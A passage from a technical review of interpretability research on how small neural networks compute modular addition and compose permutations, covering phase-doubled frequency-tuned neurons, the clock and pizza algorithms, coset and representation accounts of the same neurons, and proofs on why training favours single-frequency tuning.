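and its effect on the logit of $c$ follows $\cos(wc+\psi)$. (The phase has a plus sign here, so the wave peaks where $wc = -\psi$.) When Yip and colleagues plotted the output phase $\psi$ against the input phase $\varphi$ for frequency 12, the points fell on the line $\psi = 2\varphi$, with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

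Because of the factor of 2, the answer a neuron promotes most is the sum to which it responds most. For a given distance between $a$ and $b$, the neuron fires most strongly when $w(a+b) = -2\varphi$, and it raises the logit of $c$ most when $wc = -2\varphi$. But it also fires for many other sums, and it raises and lowers the same answers whichever sum it fires for.

The phases in a cluster cover the whole circle. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049 radians. If phases were drawn independently at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to their mean, so the phases look more randomly scattered than evenly spaced.

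### Each neuron as a rectangle under a curve

The factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is the same for every neuron in the cluster, so it can be taken outside ReLU, leaving its absolute value in front. If the factor is negative, the remaining wave changes sign. That amounts to adding $\pi$ to $\varphi$, which adds $2\pi$ to the output phase and changes nothing there. What remains is a sum over neurons, and with many neurons whose phases cover the circle, the sum approaches an integral over the phase:

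$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Substitute $\theta = \varphi + w(a+b)/2$. The first factor becomes $\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$ and the second becomes $\cos(2\theta - w(a+b-c))$. The integral still covers one full circle, so its starting point does not matter.
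2. Expand the second factor into $\cos 2\theta\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \sin 2\theta\sin(w(a+b-c))$. The sine part integrates to zero, since $\sin 2\theta$ has opposite values at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ while $\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$ has equal ones.
3. ReLU is zero outside the range from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$. Inside it, $\cos\theta\cos 2\theta = \tfrac12\cos\theta + \tfrac12\cos 3\theta$, which integrates to $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

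The right-hand side is the wave the algorithm needs, and it no longer contains any individual neuron's phase. The layer needs no built-in multiplication because ReLU supplies the nonlinearity, and summing over phases keeps the useful part of the neurons' outputs.

A trained network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. A neuron's phase sets its rectangle's position, the integrand at that phase sets the height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets the width. Suppose the neurons have equal weights and evenly spaced phases, one of which lines up exactly with the input. For the right answer, the total area is 0.785 with eight neurons and 0.693 with sixteen, while the exact value is 0.667.

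The integral also shows how little a single neuron's behavior reveals about the answer. At the right answer, the height is $\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos 2\theta$. For any given input, this is zero for half of the phases, because the neuron doesn't fire, positive for a quarter, and negative for the remaining quarter. So about as many neurons lower the right answer's logit as raise it. The right answer still wins because the neurons that raise it fire more strongly. They add 0.94 to the integral, and those that lower it subtract 0.28.

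Doubled phases could also explain the cancellation in the network of Nanda and colleagues, where neurons send the logits many waves that addition does not need. A wave of $a$ alone or of $b$ alone enters the activation with a shift of $\varphi$, and a wave of $a-b$ enters with no shift because the two phases cancel. When these waves are multiplied by an output wave with a shift of $2\varphi$ and summed over evenly spread phases, they come to zero. A wave of $a+b$ does not cancel, because it has the same shift of $2\varphi$ as the output. This requires the phases in the cluster to cover the circle, which cannot be seen from any one neuron.

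### How closely the trained weights follow the integral

Yip and colleagues checked the account first by measuring the difference between the network's sums and the integral on every input, and then by calculating a bound on that difference from the weights alone. The table gives both as fractions of the integral's average size.

| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
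| Guaranteed bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the top of a rectangle can miss the curve by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Summing this over the neurons and adding a term for output phases that are not exactly double gives the bound, which does not depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$ and so holds for all inputs. An account that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1, so a guarantee of 0.48 or 0.70 is somewhat informative. These bounds are still 11 to 16 times the measured error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to rectangles that are not centered on their phases, which produce both positive and negative errors. They don't know how to account for the cancellation without a lot of computation.

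These figures concern only the $|x|/2$ term in $\text{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. That term produces all of the $\tfrac23$ in the integral, and the linear term contributes zero. The bound also covers only each cluster's main wave. Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the complete logits to future work.

The other 150 networks mostly fit the same description, though less neatly. In 100 of the 151, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons break the rule. Yip and colleagues ran their remaining checks on the 100:

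- In 78 of them, the phases double with an $R^2$ above 0.9 at every key frequency.
- In 54, the average gap between phases exceeds the standard deviation of the gaps. This is a weak test of even spacing, since randomly drawn phases would land close to the borderline.
- The 100 networks have 358 clusters between them, and in 295 of these (82%) the measured errors are all below 0.1.

The numerical integration account therefore describes most of these networks well. It is less clear how well it describes the 51 networks that failed the matching test, because the error figures don't include them.

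### Adding up three neurons by hand

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same structure in a network without attention. The network has 512 ReLU neurons and was trained to add modulo 23 on all 529 input pairs. Each neuron's input and output weights follow cosines of one frequency, with the output phase twice the input phase. The neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread almost evenly.

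They then replaced ReLU in the finished network with other functions, without any further training:

| Function used in place of ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$, $x^2$, $x^4$ or $x^8$ | 100% |
| $e^x$ or $\log(1+e^{2x})$ | 100% |
| $x$ | 4.1% |
| $x^3$ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3% accuracy. The functions that work all have an even part, one that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$, and the two that fail have none. This agrees with the integral, where only the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes. It also suggests that much of what a researcher would record about a neuron here, such as the inputs on which it is inactive, is incidental. Neurons that use $x^2$ are almost never inactive, yet the network adds just as accurately with them.

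Because of this result, He and colleagues could use $x^2$ for their theory, which makes the algebra exact. A neuron squares the sum of two waves with phase $\varphi$. In a plain-language article with the same title, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that the doubled phase comes from this step, since multiplying $\cos(wa+\varphi)$ by $\cos(wb+\varphi)$ produces a wave of $a+b$ with phase $2\varphi$, and the output weights align with it. Up to a constant, the neuron adds the following to the logit of $c$:

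$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the signal, which peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase, and together they can easily outweigh the signal.

Take $p = 7$, frequency 1, and the inputs 2 and 3, so the right answer is 5. The table gives the bracket for three neurons with different phases, without the factor in front, which is 0.812 for all three.

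| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | 1.55 | 0.97 | −0.35 | −1.40 | −1.40 | −0.35 | 0.97 |
| Phase $2\pi/3$ | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.53 |
| Phase $4\pi/3$ | −1.96 | −3.87 | −2.87 | 0.29 | 3.23 | 3.74 | 1.43 |
| Total | −0.67 | −2.70 | −2.70 | −0.67 | 1.87 | 3.00 | 1.87 |

The neuron with phase 0 has its highest score, 1.55, at the answer 0. Its score at the right answer, 5, is only −0.35, the sum of a signal term of 1 and noise terms of −0.45 and −0.90. Adding the three neurons' scores cancels the noise for every answer, because their doubled phases are spaced a third of a circle apart, and so are their quadrupled phases. The total is exactly $3\cos(2\pi(5-c)/7)$, which is highest at $c = 5$.

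The neuron with phase $4\pi/3$ also ranks 5 first, but only by coincidence. A neuron's output weights are fixed and its squared activation is never negative, so the inputs change how strongly it promotes an answer but not which answer it ranks first. This neuron would rank 5 first for 1 + 1 as well. Each of the three neurons alone is right for 7 of the 49 input pairs, while together they are right for all 49.

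Three neurons per frequency are enough only because squaring produces few waves. The sharp corner in ReLU adds more waves, and three phases do not cancel all of them. A ReLU network therefore needs more neurons for a clean result, as the rectangles with eight and sixteen neurons showed.

### What the vote leaves uncancelled

He and colleagues call the combined effect majority voting and prove what it yields over all frequencies. They assume that the neurons have equal strength $s$, that each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies has $N$ of them, and that within each cluster the waves with doubled phases and those with quadrupled phases sum to zero. The logits are then

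$$\frac{sN}{2}\left(-1 + \frac{p}{2}[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}[c = 2b]\right)$$

where a square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. The right answer has the highest logit, but there are two false peaks, at $2a$ and $2b$. With $p = 7$, inputs 2 and 3, and three neurons of strength 1 for each of the three frequencies, the right answer 5 scores 3.75. The answers 4 and 6 score 1.13, and all the others score −1.5.

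The false peaks arise because squaring the sum of two waves also produces a wave of $2a$ and a wave of $2b$, each half as strong as the wave of $a+b$. Both have a shift of $2\varphi$, so they match the output phase, and no choice of phases can remove them without removing the signal. They are another way of writing the factor that depends on $a-b$. With the factor in front included, the right answer in the three-neuron example leads by 0.92 for the inputs 2 and 3, but by only 0.06 for two inputs that differ by 3, which lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

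In the theorem, the right answer's lead over a false peak is $sNp/8$, so increasing the weights or the number of neurons can make the network's answer arbitrarily certain. When $a = b$, the false peaks coincide with the right answer and the lead is even larger.

To test how much the spread of frequencies and phases matters, He and colleagues built 128-neuron networks directly from the formulas, keeping the neurons' strength fixed. With all frequencies present and phases spread over the full circle, the loss was $7.4 \cdot 10^{-15}$. With only four frequencies it rose to 0.029 on average, and with one to 1.64. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, higher than the 3.14 that comes from guessing among 23 answers. Every neuron in that last network had the right frequency and a properly doubled phase, so inspecting the neurons one at a time would have revealed no problem.

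### What a single-frequency label leaves out

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their network's logits, while the pizza formula, which is weak for opposite inputs, explained 86%. This was puzzling because the network has constant attention, so its logits should follow the pizza formula. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. Something that passes through the linear half was therefore bringing the logits closer to the clock formula.

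They traced it to the neurons' second-largest frequency, which is almost always twice the main one. For example, neurons with a main frequency of 12 also have a small wave of frequency 24. Doubling a main frequency of 22 gives 44, which is the same as 15 on 59 numbers. The small wave's phase is consistently about $2\varphi + \pi$. Across all 151 networks, the second-largest frequency is twice the main one in around 84% of the neurons.

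Doubling the frequency and the phase gives the small wave a route to the logits that the main wave lacks. The small wave contributes

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)$$

to the pre-activation, multiplied by its size. The linear half of ReLU passes this on at half strength. Since its shift of $2\varphi$ matches the output phase, it survives the sum over neurons, whereas the main wave, with its shift of $\varphi$, cancels in the linear half. Per unit of the small wave's size, the sum comes to

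$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to −1, so the whole expression becomes positive and supports the right answer in exactly the cases where the main wave does not.

An idealized cluster with evenly spread phases shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the small wave is a fifth as large as the main one. It then makes up just under 4% of the pre-activation's variance, so a researcher would report that a single frequency explains 96% of the neuron. The table shows how strongly the whole cluster sends the wave $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logits.

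| Positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle | Main wave alone | With the small wave |
|---|---|---|
| Same point | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| A quarter of the circle apart | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Almost opposite | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The small wave weakens the signal where it was strongest and strengthens it where it had nearly vanished. The resulting signal depends much less on $a-b$, which is why the logits look like those of the clock algorithm.

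The small waves probably widen the margin on difficult pairs, since Yip and colleagues note that the network would work with the absolute-value half by itself, and other frequencies also help with the inputs on which one cluster is weak. They did not test the network with only the small waves removed. A low loss requires that margin, and replacing each neuron with its best single-frequency wave would remove the margin despite an excellent fit.

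### Whether the clock and the pizza differ in their neurons

If constant attention gives pizza-like neurons and clock-like logits, the pizza and clock algorithms may be more alike than they seem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025) argues that trained networks use the same first-layer representation in both cases. It calls a neuron simple if its pre-activation has the two-wave form $\cos(wa+\varphi_L) + \cos(wb+\varphi_R)$ that McCracken and colleagues describe.

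The paper proves that the two phases determine the shape of a cluster's pre-activations. If $\varphi_L = \varphi_R$ in every neuron, all the pre-activations are combinations of two quantities, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and plotting one against the other over all inputs fills a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the cluster needs four quantities, $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, and the points form a torus. A clock would place the points on a circle according to $a+b$ alone, which simple neurons cannot do.

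Independent phases avoid the pizza's weak spot. A simple neuron responds weakly when $w(a-b) + \varphi_L - \varphi_R$ is near half a turn, and if the difference between the phases varies, each neuron has its weak spot at a different distance between $a$ and $b$. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers this case in its proof that random phases suffice. The two input phases are independent there, and the output phase is their sum, which generalizes the doubling. A ReLU neuron's average contribution to the logit of $c$ is then

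$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

without any factor that depends on $a-b$. The proof says little about networks of realistic size. Its bound on the chance of a wrong answer falls below 1 only at about nine billion neurons for $p = 113$, while the networks in the paper's own experiments have 2,000. Real networks need far fewer than the bound suggests, partly because the proof allows for the least favorable choice of frequencies.

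*On the geometry and topology of representations* tests which shape occurs in practice by comparing hundreds of trained networks that add modulo 59. For each neuron, it records the pair of inputs that produces the largest activation. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where $a$ and $b$ are equal or nearly equal, and the recorded pairs cluster around $a = b$ under both learned and constant attention. The distributions of these pairs for the two kinds of attention are 0.024 apart on a statistical measure of distance. The distribution for a plain MLP that receives the sum of the two input vectors is 0.097 from one and 0.124 from the other.

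The paper also examines two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one as an example of the clock and the other of the pizza. In each, two dimensions capture more than 99% of the variation in a cluster's pre-activations, and the points form the same disc. The torus appears only in networks that receive the two input vectors side by side, with separate weights for each. The paper concludes from this that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

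The theorem alone cannot support that conclusion, because it assumes simple neurons and so excludes waves of $a+b$. The conclusion also depends on measurements, which show that simple neurons describe most but not all of what happens under learned attention. For example, two attention heads in the network of Nanda and colleagues multiply waves. Still, the examples from Zhong and colleagues are hard to dismiss, because they had chosen that network as an example of the clock and its neurons turned out to have the pizza's disc.

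## The permutation network whose neurons were read in two different ways

Researchers largely agree that the neurons of a modular addition network are tuned to single frequencies, even when they describe the algorithm differently. They disagree more sharply about a network that composes permutations. Two teams trained it in the same way but reached different conclusions about what its neurons compute.

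A permutation of five objects is a rule for rearranging them among five places. There are 120 such rules. The network receives two of them, $a$ and $b$, and has to output $ab$, the rule equivalent to applying $b$ first and then $a$. The order matters, unlike in addition. If $a$ swaps places 1 and 2 and $b$ swaps places 2 and 3, then $ab$ moves the object in place 1 to place 2, while $ba$ moves it to place 3.

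In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) analyzed one such network in detail. It has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention, though they found similar patterns in transformers. Each neuron's pre-activation is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on $a$ and one that depends only on $b$. Three lists of 120 numbers therefore describe a neuron completely: its response to each left input, its response to each right input, and its effect on each logit.

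### Cosets and representations

The permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element leaves the others unchanged when combined with them, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and bracketing a longer combination differently doesn't change the result. The numbers modulo $p$ also form a group under addition, called a cyclic group.

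A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone are a subgroup of $S_5$, because applying two of them in a row also leaves place 5 alone. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, made by combining all its elements with one fixed element. Under addition modulo 6, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. In $S_5$, the subgroup that leaves place 5 alone has five "left" cosets, which sort the permutations by where they move the object in place 5. Its five "right" cosets sort them by which object they move to place 5. Another subgroup contains the 60 even permutations, which can be built from an even number of swaps. Its two cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

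A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For instance, one can write each permutation in $S_5$ as a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones that reorders a list of five numbers. A list of five equal numbers never changes, so this representation splits into a trivial one-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. The four-dimensional part, called the standard representation, is irreducible, which means it doesn't split further. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, including the sign representation, which assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

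In modular addition, the frequencies play this role. For frequency $k$ and $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, one can assign to the number $n$ the matrix

$$\rho_k(n) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos w_k n & -\sin w_k n \\ \sin w_k n & \cos w_k n \end{pmatrix}$$

which rotates the plane by the angle $w_k n$. Rotating by $w_k b$ and then by $w_k a$ is the same as rotating by $w_k(a+b)$, so $\rho_k(a)\rho_k(b) = \rho_k(a+b)$. Written out, this is the pair of identities for $\cos(s+t)$ and $\sin(s+t)$ in Fourier multiplication. A neuron tuned to one frequency is therefore a neuron tuned to one irreducible representation of the cyclic group.

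### Neurons grouped by representation

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks compose permutations by the same method, with larger matrices:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, compute the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens at $c = ab$.

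With the rotation matrices above, the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the score from Fourier multiplication.

Their network's logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation and 0.509 with those of the sign representation. Together, the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the logits' variance, and the other representations had no correlation with the logits. The neurons fell into separate groups of 119 standard neurons, 7 sign neurons and 2 that never fired.

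In the standard neurons, entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ accounted for 77% of the variance in the activations and entries of $\rho(ab)$ for only 11%. These shares are close to those of the idealized modular addition neuron, where the wave of $a+b$ also made up 11%. Again, only the smaller part, here $\rho(ab)$, affected the loss. Removing the $\rho(ab)$ part of the standard representation raised the loss from $2.4 \cdot 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing among 120 answers, while removing the parts that depend on $a$ or $b$ alone had no effect.

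Chughtai and colleagues could read the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from weighted sums of the activations with almost no error. But they did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, so step 2 remained as unexplained as it was in the first study of modular addition.

### Neurons that take only a few values

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup, training 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on permutations of six objects. A histogram of one neuron's responses to the left input showed only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup.

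To look for this pattern in other neurons, they measured how much a list of responses $f$ varies within the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{\text{cosets } K \text{ of } H} \text{Var}(f \text{ on } K)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

A neuron that is constant on every coset scores 0. The formula adds up the variances without averaging them, so a neuron unrelated to a subgroup with six cosets would score around 6.

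One of their examples is neuron 115 in one of the $S_5$ networks. With the places numbered from 0 to 4, its subgroup consists of the 20 permutations that move place $x$ to place $ux + v$ modulo 5, where $u$ is not 0, and it has six cosets. After 100,000 training steps the neuron scored 2.96, so the variance within an average coset was still about half of the total. By 130,000 steps the score was below $10^{-5}$, and the neuron was practically constant on each coset.

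$S_5$ has 156 subgroups, few enough to try each one on every neuron. More than 99.2% of the neurons in all 228 networks scored below 1 for at least one subgroup, and the vast majority of these scored below $10^{-6}$. In 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, deleting the few neurons that scored 1 or more for every subgroup left accuracy unchanged. In the other two, accuracy fell to 99% and 98%.

### How coset membership identifies a permutation

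Stander and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a neuron whose pre-activation is the sum of two numbers from this table:

| Place $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part, if $a$ moves the object in place $k$ to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right part, if $b$ moves the object in place 5 to place $k$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose $b$ moves the object in place 5 to place 2, and $a$ moves the object in place 2 to place 1. Then $ab$ moves the object in place 5 to place 1, and the two parts, 2 and −2, add up to 0. The parts cancel if and only if $ab$ makes that move.

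Of the 25 combinations of left and right parts, five sum to zero, ten to a positive number and ten to a negative number. The neuron fires only for the positive sums, so when it fires, $ab$ does not move the object in place 5 to place 1. Its output weights lower the logits of the 24 permutations that do. When the neuron outputs 0, $ab$ may or may not make this move, because ReLU also turns the ten negative sums into 0. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires in those ten cases.

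There are 25 possible moves from one place to another, and each permutation makes five of them. Once neurons have ruled out the other 20, only one permutation is left. The sign neurons work the same way with two cosets, and narrow the answer to the even or the odd permutations.

### The tests and their repetition on another task

To check this account, Stander and colleagues changed their trained networks in several ways and predicted the effects. Left and right inputs use different kinds of cosets, so swapping their lists should ruin the network's performance. Reversing the sign of one list should also ruin it, because the parts would no longer cancel, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then replace two. Noise that raises pre-activations should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because raising them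 makes silent neurons fire.

All of these predictions came true. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so these networks cannot be using cosets. The table gives averages over 128 networks for each task.

| Change | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Addition: accuracy | Addition: loss |
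|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $2.0 \cdot 10^{-6}$ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Left and right lists swapped | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Left sign reversed | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Both signs reversed | 100% | $2.0 \cdot 10^{-6}$ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | $3.7 \cdot 10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

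Every change has the same kind of effect on both tasks. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it. Stander and colleagues gave particular weight to the improvement with the absolute value, which they thought the representation account could not predict. In modular addition, the improvement has a simple explanation without cosets, because the absolute-value half of ReLU produces the whole signal and the linear half cancels between neurons.

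### Why the same neurons fit both descriptions

The two accounts are closer than they look, because counting cosets and computing traces can give the same scores. Suppose the layer had a perfect on/off switch for each of the 25 moves. Arranged in a grid, the switches would be the 5-by-5 matrix of $ab$. Suppose also that an answer $c$ scores a point for each move it shares with $ab$. The number of points is the trace of the 5-by-5 matrix of $abc^{-1}$, which counts the places that $abc^{-1}$ leaves alone. The trivial part of the 5-by-5 representation always contributes 1 to this trace, and the standard representation contributes the rest:

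| Moves that $c$ shares with $ab$ | Number of answers $c$ | Trace in the standard representation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 0 | 44 | −1 |

A network that counts cosets should therefore have logits that correlate highly with traces. It is also unsurprising that Chughtai and colleagues could extract $\rho(ab)$ from the layer, even though no single neuron multiplies matrices.

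The overlap extends to single neurons. If a neuron's responses depend only on where a permutation moves the object in place 5, they lie entirely within the standard representation, apart from a constant. Stander and colleagues show that the subgroup of neuron 115 likewise corresponds to a single five-dimensional representation. A researcher who tests only for representations or only for cosets will get an excellent fit to such neurons.

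Each description leaves out something that the other captures. The number of places a permutation leaves alone, minus 1, belongs purely to the standard representation. But it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The representation account allows neurons like this, but the networks don't seem to have them. Conversely, many subgroups correspond to several representations. For the subgroup that keeps places 1 to 3 separate from places 4 and 5, the split is 56% to 44% between two of them. Yet each coset neuron corresponds to only one representation, and Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why.

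They also compared the neurons' output weights. Pairs of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons for different subgroups of the same type, which often share a representation, had a correlation of about 0. They concluded that the network treats cosets, not representations, as units. This argument is weaker than it seems, because different entries of one representation's matrix are also uncorrelated, so neurons that each handled a different entry would give the same result.

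### An account of how the neurons combine

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise picture of how the neurons work together. They found that each representation the network uses has a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the smallest such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each place. A neuron's responses come from such a set, and Wu and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to satisfying both earlier descriptions.

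What they add is a rule for the whole group of neurons. Write $t_1, \dots, t_5$ for the components of the five vectors along one fixed direction. There is a neuron for each of the 25 moves, and all of them use the same five numbers. For the move from place $j$ to place $i$, the activation is

$$\text{ReLU}(t_k - t_m)$$

where $a$ moves the object in place $k$ to place $i$, and $b$ moves the object in place $j$ to place $m$. The neuron in the earlier table is the one for the move from 5 to 1, with $t$ equal to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

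An answer $c$ makes five moves, one from each place $j$, and loses points to the five corresponding neurons. Apart from a constant, its logit is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}(t_{k_j} - t_{m_j})$$

If $c = ab$, then $k_j = m_j$ for every $j$, and the sum is 0. For any other answer, the $k_j$ and the $m_j$ run through the same five places in different orders. The five differences still add up to 0, but they are not all 0 as long as the numbers $t$ are distinct. At least one difference is therefore positive, so the wrong answer scores lower than the right one. The total over five neurons thus identifies the right answer, even though ReLU makes it ambiguous what a single neuron's output of 0 means. With the numbers above, the closest wrong answer is 2 points behind for all inputs.

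This account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Across 50 training runs, their networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have four dimensions. The smallest vector set has five members for the standard representation and ten for the product. A complete group of neurons needs one neuron per pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 of the layer's 128 neurons, while the product needs 100.

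To test how much of a network their account explains, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy, much as Yip and colleagues did for modular addition. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Trying all 14,400 input pairs took 2.2 seconds per network and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. A program based on their account took only 0.75 seconds, because it used an idealized network that has the same lead on every input and so needs to be run only once. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and its lower bound averaged 50.4% across all 100. A program based on the coset account could not guarantee any accuracy above zero for any network, though Wu and colleagues concede that some of its assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

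The guarantee averages 50.4% because it is near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. In 45 networks, Wu and colleagues found a definite departure from their account, either because the numbers $t$ differed from neuron to neuron or because neurons for some of the pairs were missing. They suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum, as modular addition networks approximate an integral. The individual neurons in all 100 networks fitted both a single representation and the cosets of a subgroup, so in about half of the networks an excellent description of every neuron was not enough to explain how the network gets its answers.

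### Cosets that are only approximate

McCracken and colleagues argue that a looser definition of coset applies to addition modulo a prime, where there are no useful subgroups. With modulus 66, the inputs fall on only six positions of a wave of frequency 11, one for each remainder modulo 6, so a neuron tuned to that wave is constant on exact cosets. With modulus 67, the inputs fall on 67 different positions, but a step of 6 hardly changes the position, because 6 times 11 is 66, one short of a full cycle of 67. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers with this step, such as 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12, an approximate coset, and they prove that single-frequency ReLU neurons in the first layer fire only on approximate cosets.

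They take this as a common description of both tasks and conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate coset circuits. But the description is much looser for addition. If the wave peaks at 0, the approximate coset on which it is positive contains 33 of the 67 numbers, and the neuron's response varies from almost nothing to its maximum within it. Any single-frequency wave is positive on a run like this, so the theorem adds little to what a researcher already knows from the frequency. Networks trained with modulus 66 tended to learn frequencies with exact cosets, which is more informative because frequency tuning alone would not predict it.

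McCracken and colleagues did not test groups between the cyclic and the permutation groups. The standard definition of a representation already covers both tasks, since frequencies are the irreducible representations of a cyclic group. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, training a simplified network leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation.

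## Why training gives a neuron one frequency, and when it does not

Neurons in addition networks usually follow a single frequency, and neurons in permutation networks usually follow a single irreducible representation, the counterpart of a frequency in other groups. Recent proofs and experiments suggest that training produces this tuning even though the tasks allow other solutions. They also identify cases where training produces a different result.

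### Adding without tuned neurons

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, built a network that adds correctly without any neuron tuned to a single frequency. It uses the activation $x^2$ and works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of inputs. For the pair (3, 5), both neurons have an input weight of 1 for $a = 3$. Their input weights for $b = 5$ are 1 and −1, and their output weights for the answer 8 are 1/4 and −1/4. On the input (3, 5) the activations are 4 and 0, so the logit of 8 is 1. If only one of the two numbers matches, both activations are 1 and the contributions cancel. Each neuron has one nonzero weight for $a$, one for $b$ and one for the answer, so each of these three lists of weights contains every frequency equally.

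This network needs $2p^2$ neurons, or 25,538 for $p = 113$, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 512. But an untuned network can also be narrow. Suppose each ReLU neuron receives the ordinary sum $n = a + b$ minus its own threshold. The combination

$$\text{ReLU}(n-s+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(n-s) + \text{ReLU}(n-s-1)$$

equals 1 if $n = s$ and 0 for every other whole number. With $p = 113$, neurons with the 225 thresholds from −1 to 223 are enough to detect every possible sum, and the logit of 7 can then combine the detectors for 7 and 120. The input weights of these neurons rise in a straight line from 0 to 112, and the strongest frequency explains only about 61% of their variance. The task therefore doesn't force neurons to be tuned, even in a layer of realistic width.

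### Why a wide margin favors one frequency

Morwani and colleagues use the margin to explain the preference for tuned neurons. The margin is the correct logit's lead over the highest wrong logit, on the input where that lead is smallest. Larger weights give a larger margin, so a fair comparison requires networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem connects the margin to training: if the penalty on large weights is weak enough, the network with the lowest penalized loss comes close to the largest margin possible for its size.

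The advantage of a single frequency already appears in the formula for one neuron. Averaged over all inputs and wrong answers, the neuron's contribution to the lead is proportional to

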